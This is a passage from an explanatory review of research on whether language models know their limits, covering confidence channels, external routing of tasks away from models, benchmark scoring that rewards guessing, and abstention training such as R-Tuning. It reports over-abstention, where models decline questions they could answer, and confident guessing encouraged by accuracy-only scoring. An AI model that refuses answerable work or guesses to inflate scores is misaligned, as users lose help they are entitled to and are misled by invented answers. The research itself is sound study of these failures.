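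This close link between stated confidence and decisions is compatible with RiskEval's findings. Kumaran's study measures whether confidence predicts which answers a model withholds, while RiskEval measures whether a model withholds more answers as the penalty rises. If a model withheld every answer in which it had less than 20% confidence, whatever the penalty, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, but it would abstain no more often at a penalty of 100 than at a penalty of 1.

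### Different ways of expressing doubt

A model can also seem more or less aware of its limits depending on how it is asked to express them. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and the white box is ruled out, so nobody can tell whether the pencil is in the blue one. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

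The researchers then strengthened twenty internal features that promoted words such as "might". This changed 30 of 82 mistaken answers to "I don't know", but lowered only 1 of 241 mistaken scores below the maximum. Hedging words and abstention seem to share some internal mechanisms that have little influence on the scores. Comparing this model's abstentions with its numerical confidence would show a large mismatch, much of it due to measuring confidence in numbers. These results come from one small model and from puzzles that contain task gaps, so they may not extend to statements about capability limits.

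Whether models state the limits of evidence also depends on the kind of answer requested. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) showed four commercial models correlations between AI use and results at work that did not establish causation. The models warned about this in 91.7% to 100% of their replies when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for practical advice. After a request to reconsider the causal relationships, the warnings returned in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

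The academic prompt encourages caution, so these models mentioned the limits of the evidence mainly when cued. A developer who asks a model about its limits cannot assume that it will mention them in another conversation.

Jason Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, compared five signs of doubt on the same questions, each in a new conversation. Wang calls them channels:

| Channel | What the model could do |
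|---|---|
| Wager | Bet 1 to 10 points on its answer |
| Opt-out | Answer for +3 if right and −1 if wrong, or skip for +1 |
| Choice of difficulty | Try a hard question for +5 or −3, or an easy one for +1 or 0 |
| Tools | Use a calculator or web search, ask an expert or flag the question for review |
| Ordinary reply | Answer freely, while the researcher counts hedges and caveats |

The channels that use points have clear best policies. In the opt-out channel, a model with probability *p* of being right earns 3*p* − (1 − *p*) on average by answering, which is more than the one point for skipping when *p* is above 0.5. The wager is less suitable for measuring degrees of confidence. To maximize its expected score, a model should bet 10 whenever its chance of being right is above 50% and 1 whenever it is below, so a bet of 6 has no obvious meaning.

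If all five channels reflected the same uncertainty, they would single out the same questions. But the average rank correlation between pairs of channels, where 1 would mean complete agreement, was close to zero for most of the eight models with enough data. It ranged from −0.061 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.356 for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the disagreement may be noise from crude measures such as counting caveats, but a result from any one channel is a weak guide to the others.

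### Should something else make the decision?

If a model's statements don't reliably predict its behaviour, its developers could take the decision away from it. MIRROR tests this idea on 16 models from eight developers. Each task had two parts from different subjects, such as arithmetic and social reasoning. Wang used scores from an earlier test to label each model's weak subjects, which were those where it scored below its own median.

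The models did the tasks under four conditions: without their scores, with their scores, with their scores and an instruction on how to act, and under a program that used the scores to decide what they could handle alone. Wang measured *confident failures*, the share of parts in weak subjects that a model attempted by itself and got wrong. The last two columns below cover parts in all subjects for 11 of the models, and the final column gives the share of the parts a model handled alone that it got right.

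| Condition | Confident failures in weak subjects | Parts the model handled alone | Accuracy on those parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 89.8% | 36% |
| Own scores | 0.605 | 84.7% | 37% |
| Own scores and an instruction | 0.514 | 76.5% | 38% |
| External routing | 0.143 | 45.7% | 46% |

Showing the models their scores made no significant difference. Adding an instruction significantly reduced confident failures, but the accuracy column suggests that it worked mostly by making the models hand over more parts, and that they became little better at choosing which ones to keep. The routing program cut confident failures by 76%. Wang concludes that external control, rather than better self-knowledge, is the way to make AI agents safer.

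The problem with this conclusion is that the measure never counts a part the model hands over as a failure, even if the person or tool that receives it gets it wrong. The measure also counts only parts in weak subjects, so a program that hands those over will reduce confident failures almost automatically. In another of Wang's comparisons, a rule that handed over every part in a weak subject was therefore guaranteed to bring the rate to 0.0%, while a rule that handed over the same number of parts according to the model's confidence left it at 31.7%.

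The routing program also handed over some work unnecessarily, as the models would not have failed on 38.7% of the parts it passed on. If the recipients always got these parts right, overall success would rise from 42.6% to 75.3%, but they were right in only 50.2% of a set of 540 handovers. Wang estimates that with 50% accuracy, routing would raise success to 47.5%, from 37.3% when the models do everything.

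Most of that gain would not require knowing any model's weaknesses. The program handed over 49.9% of the parts in this analysis. If it had chosen them at random, success would have been

0.501 × 37.3% + 0.499 × 50% ≈ 43.6%.

About 6 of the 10 points come from using a more accurate helper, and about 4 from choosing which parts to hand over. Giving the helper everything would have achieved 50%, but it would have taken more time and labour.

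Those 4 points, and the rise in accuracy on the parts that models kept, are still evidence for external compensation, because the program used the same scores that the models had seen and largely ignored. The reduction in confident failures was still 53% to 61% in a separate analysis using three definitions of a weak subject. Better self-knowledge could still help, because the scores described only whole subjects. A model that knew its chances on each question could keep the easy questions in a weak subject and hand over the hard ones in a strong subject.

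External control also depends on someone else having accurate information about the model. Moon tried a separate program that asked a model whether its answer was correct. The program used questions with known answers to convert the probability of "yes" into a chance of being right, then applied the threshold itself. At a threshold of 0.5, the models answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, compared with only 7% with 82% accuracy when the "I abstain" line was used. The program scored higher overall because it let the models answer many more questions on which answering was worthwhile.

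That conversion used labelled questions from the same collections as the test. It transferred poorly when Moon set it up on general trivia and applied it to questions about subjects of varying popularity. The program answered too many of them, and at a threshold of 0.75 it scored below both the "I abstain" line and declining everything.

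## Does training teach models their limits or only a habit of declining?

A model trained to say "I don't know" may have learned to recognise the questions it would get wrong, or it may have learned only a habit, such as declining more often or declining questions on certain topics.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring favours models that guess, just as an exam without penalties favours students who fill in every blank. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first declines the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 10 of them right and 30 wrong, and scores about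 70. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the second would score about 40 and the first would still score 60. Declining scores better on average when the penalty is more than a third of a point.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods, so a method that makes a model decline to answer more often can look worse. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know".

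*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in tests of Gemini 3 Pro and three other leading models. Each model answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two attempts inconsistent. This check cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. About a third of the withheld answers were right. A benchmark that counts only right answers would therefore score Gemini 10 points lower with the check. If each error instead lost a point, the check would raise Gemini's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

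This argument explains why developers might end up with models that guess, but not how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another source, the people who rate answers for training, who often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

Training on problems with checkable answers can create the same incentive. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer to a mathematics problem and 0.2 for using the right format, so declining could earn no more than a wrong guess. They then tested the models on AbstentionBench, which includes questions that can't be answered as asked. When the prompt invited abstention, the share of unanswerable questions that a 14-billion-parameter model declined fell from 60% before any mathematics training to 50%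 afterward. Without the invitation, the share rose from 39% to 45%. The training made the model less responsive to the invitation but did not make it decline less in general.

### What pretraining provides

All of this training comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, pretraining produces invented facts even if every sentence in the text is true. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the text, a well-calibrated model spreads its probability over all possible dates, and it produces one of them when it has to continue "was born on". They estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

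That spread of probability is a sign that the model lacks the fact, but it need not affect what the model writes. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in a 318-million-parameter model they trained only on Classical Chinese, China's literary language until the early 20th century. They gave it descriptions of 92 real events, 92 invented ones, and 92 that added an invented act to a real event. In one description from the last group, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination in 1057 and presents the art of flight.

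The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the less a model expects a text. It averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixtures, so the model did distinguish between them. But phrases such as "not known" or "never heard of" appeared in only 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar prompts, compared with 8.3% of its replies to familiar ones. This is probably because officials in the old texts often wrote "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a detailed answer. Seven English and Japanese models without later training expressed doubt roughly as often on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones.

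This is a narrow case. The largest of the eight models had 1.56 billion parameters, far fewer than current chatbots, and counting stock phrases is a crude way to measure doubt. Perplexity was also measured on the event descriptions rather than the model's own answers, so it may partly reflect how common certain phrases are. One phrase from a real event occurs 40 times in the training text, while phrases from two invented events never occur. In addition, a model that has only had pretraining continues a text rather than answering a question. After a chronicle in which an explorer presents the emperor with the art of flight, "The Emperor was greatly pleased" is a sensible continuation whether or not the model has detected that the story is unfamiliar.

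The result fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that Gemma 2 could recognise names before chat training linked this ability to refusals. These experiments cannot show whether much larger models need explicit training to make such a link.

### What a habit of declining would look like

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that models can avoid inventing facts by abstaining when they are uncertain. The usual way to train a model to do this is to ask it many questions, label the ones it gets wrong "I don't know", and fine-tune it on the result. The labels come from the model's own errors, so they contain information about its limits, but the model can reproduce most of them without using that information.

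Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions about rivers right, but only 200 of 1,000 questions about painters. The label will be "I don't know" for 200 river questions and 800 painter questions. If the model learns only to decline questions about painters, it will match 1,600 of the 2,000 labels, and its accuracy on the questions it answers will rise from 50% to 80%. But it will still get 200 river questions wrong, and it will decline 200 painter questions it could have answered correctly, which is *over-abstention*.

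A model that had learned its own limits would answer the 200 painter questions it knew the answers to. On topics absent from the training, such as composers, it would also answer what it knew and decline the rest. If it later learned new facts about a painter, it would start answering questions about those facts without further training in when to decline. A model with only a habit of declining would fail these tests, because it would decide based on the topic or wording of the question.

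### R-Tuning and over-abstention

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used this recipe early, in *R-Tuning*. They put each training question once to three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on the right answers, adding "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies another version of the recipe to models that look up documents. This version replaces the answer with "I don't know".

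The questions came from ParaRel, a factual question set, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers trained models on half of the subjects in each set and tested transfer on the other half. This table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the new subjects. The scores are average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are correct. Random confidence would give a score about equal to the model's accuracy.

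| Questions on new subjects | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 3 billion parameters | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| ParaRel, 7 billion | 78.1 | 74.6 |
| ParaRel, 13 billion | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| MMLU, 3 billion | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| MMLU, 13 billion | 67.4 | 77.4 |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six comparisons, with the largest gains in the 13-billion-parameter model. On ParaRel, though, much of that gain comes from the model's low score after ordinary fine-tuning, which was 14 points below that of the 7-billion-parameter model. The scores also combine the model's statement that it is sure with the probability it assigned to its answer, so they don't measure the learned statement on its own.

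In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the models on five datasets and tested them on a sixth. R-Tuning again scored better than ordinary fine-tuning, and the researchers call declining a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. These transfer tests are better evidence than results on familiar subjects, where a model could do well by learning which wordings go with errors. Seo and colleagues' text classifier did well on ParaRel in this way, but it was little better than chance on new subjects.

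The labels have weaknesses too. If a model has a 70% chance of getting a question right, a label based on a single attempt will be "unsure" three times in ten. The "unsure" examples also contain the right answer, so the training may teach the model a fact while also teaching it to doubt that fact.

In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sample ten answers to each open-ended question and use "I don't know" as the training answer only if the share of right answers falls below a cut-off. They mainly want to avoid over-abstention, which earlier studies had found after this kind of training. The weight update that teaches a model to decline one unknown question may also make it decline questions it can answer. They estimate both effects for each training example, then emphasize the examples that mainly affect unknown questions. They report fewer invented answers and better overall results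 than earlier methods.

This makes over-abstention less likely but doesn't show what the model bases its decisions on. The derivation assumes that the training and test questions come from the same distribution, so it gives no reason to expect the benefit on new topics. A cut-off also fixes the threshold during training, although the best threshold depends on the penalty for errors.

### Training without examples of declining

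Li and colleagues suspect that models trained to refuse learn to do so only in familiar settings. Their alternative, Cognitive Pairwise Training, contains no refusals. The researchers collected solutions to 8,556 mathematics problems and paired solutions to the same problem. A much larger model judged which solution in each pair was more trustworthy, and they kept a pair only if at least five of eight judgements agreed. They trained models to reproduce 70,352 of these comparisons before the usual mathematics training.

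With this extra stage, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.2 points higher on mathematics and 5.6 points higher on abstention, measured by F1, the balance of precision and recall also used in HiL-Bench. A 32-billion-parameter model, which had no reinforcement learning, declined 64% of the unanswerable questions when the prompt invited abstention, compared with 56% after ordinary mathematics training. It also declined about 7.6% of the answerable ones, compared with 5.9%, as estimated from the reported figures. Without the invitation, the two versions differed by only about a point in precision and recall.

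The improvement on AbstentionBench came from training on comparisons of mathematics solutions, so the model can't simply have memorised which topics to refuse. But unanswerable questions have gaps in the questions themselves, so the results are weak evidence of whether the model recognises its own weaknesses. A more direct test would let the model decline mathematics problems, and researchers would then compare its choices with its success rate on each problem.

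Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, train a model's internal confidence directly. They sample several answers to each question and sort the questions by whether the model has mastered them, is confused about them or lacks the knowledge to answer them. In the first stage, the model trains on Wikipedia material suited to each group. In the second, reinforcement learning concentrates the model's probabilities when it answers correctly and spreads them out when it answers wrongly. This signal comes from the model's current answers, so it reflects what the model knows at that point in training, whereas R-Tuning's labels can go out of date as training proceeds.

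The researchers used three sets of questions for training and eight others to test transfer. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods across all eleven, and better results on tests of separating known from unknown questions. But their main measure was accuracy, which gives no credit for declining, so the gains on the eight new sets could come entirely from knowing more or reasoning better.

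### Training a model to say whether it knows

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* comes closest to testing all the marks of self-knowledge. The researchers asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Because a model could not see its answer when judging itself, it had to predict whether it knew. Over many rounds, the researchers then made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored each copy, and moved the original's weights towards those of the better copies.

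A copy earned one point for a right answer and one for correctly saying whether it knew. The first point is necessary because a model rewarded only for the second could earn full reward by answering every question wrongly and saying that it didn't know.

This table, calculated from the study's results, shows how often five models said they knew the answer, before and after training.

| Model | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong |
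|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58% → 58% | 50% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% → 71% | 15% → 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% → 81% | 24% → 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% → 69% | 19% → 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% → 73% | 12% → 39% |

A habit of declining would have lowered both figures for each model. In the smallest Qwen model, only the figure for wrong answers fell. The other four said more often that they knew the answer, especially on questions they got right. Before training, they had said they did not know at least half of the answers they could give, so the training reduced their over-abstention. After training, the models still said they did not know the answer to 19% to 42% of the questions they got right. Commercial models also say they do not know answers they can give. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested without this training, said it did not know the answer to 18% of the questions but got 82% of those right.

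The researchers report that the gains carried over to other datasets and languages. They also tested a prompt not used in training, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. In Qwen2.5 3B, agreement between answering and being right rose from 60% to 78%. A general increase in declining could explain part of this rise, but training the model only to give a yes-or-no report did affect whether it abstained. The trained model got 51% of the questions right without an invitation to decline and 41% with one, a loss of about a fifth of its right answers.

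The test with new facts used questions about invented events. The researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of them, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%, and then used only ordinary trivia to train it to judge its own knowledge. Its ability to tell which questions about the invented events it could answer improved from 0.20 to 0.65 on a scale called *d′*, which discounts any general leaning towards "yes" or "no". A model with no such leaning and a *d′* of 0.65 says "yes" to 63% of the questions it gets right and 37% of those it gets wrong. At 0.20, the figures are 54% and 46%.

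The researchers conclude that the model consulted its knowledge rather than relying on familiar cues, because the events exist nowhere else. But the model was 52% accurate after learning half of the answers, which suggests that it was right mainly on questions it had seen in training. It could have done as well or better by recognising those questions. As with unfamiliar names, researchers could separate the two explanations by repeatedly showing the model the other half of the questions without their answers, then checking whether it claimed to know those answers too.
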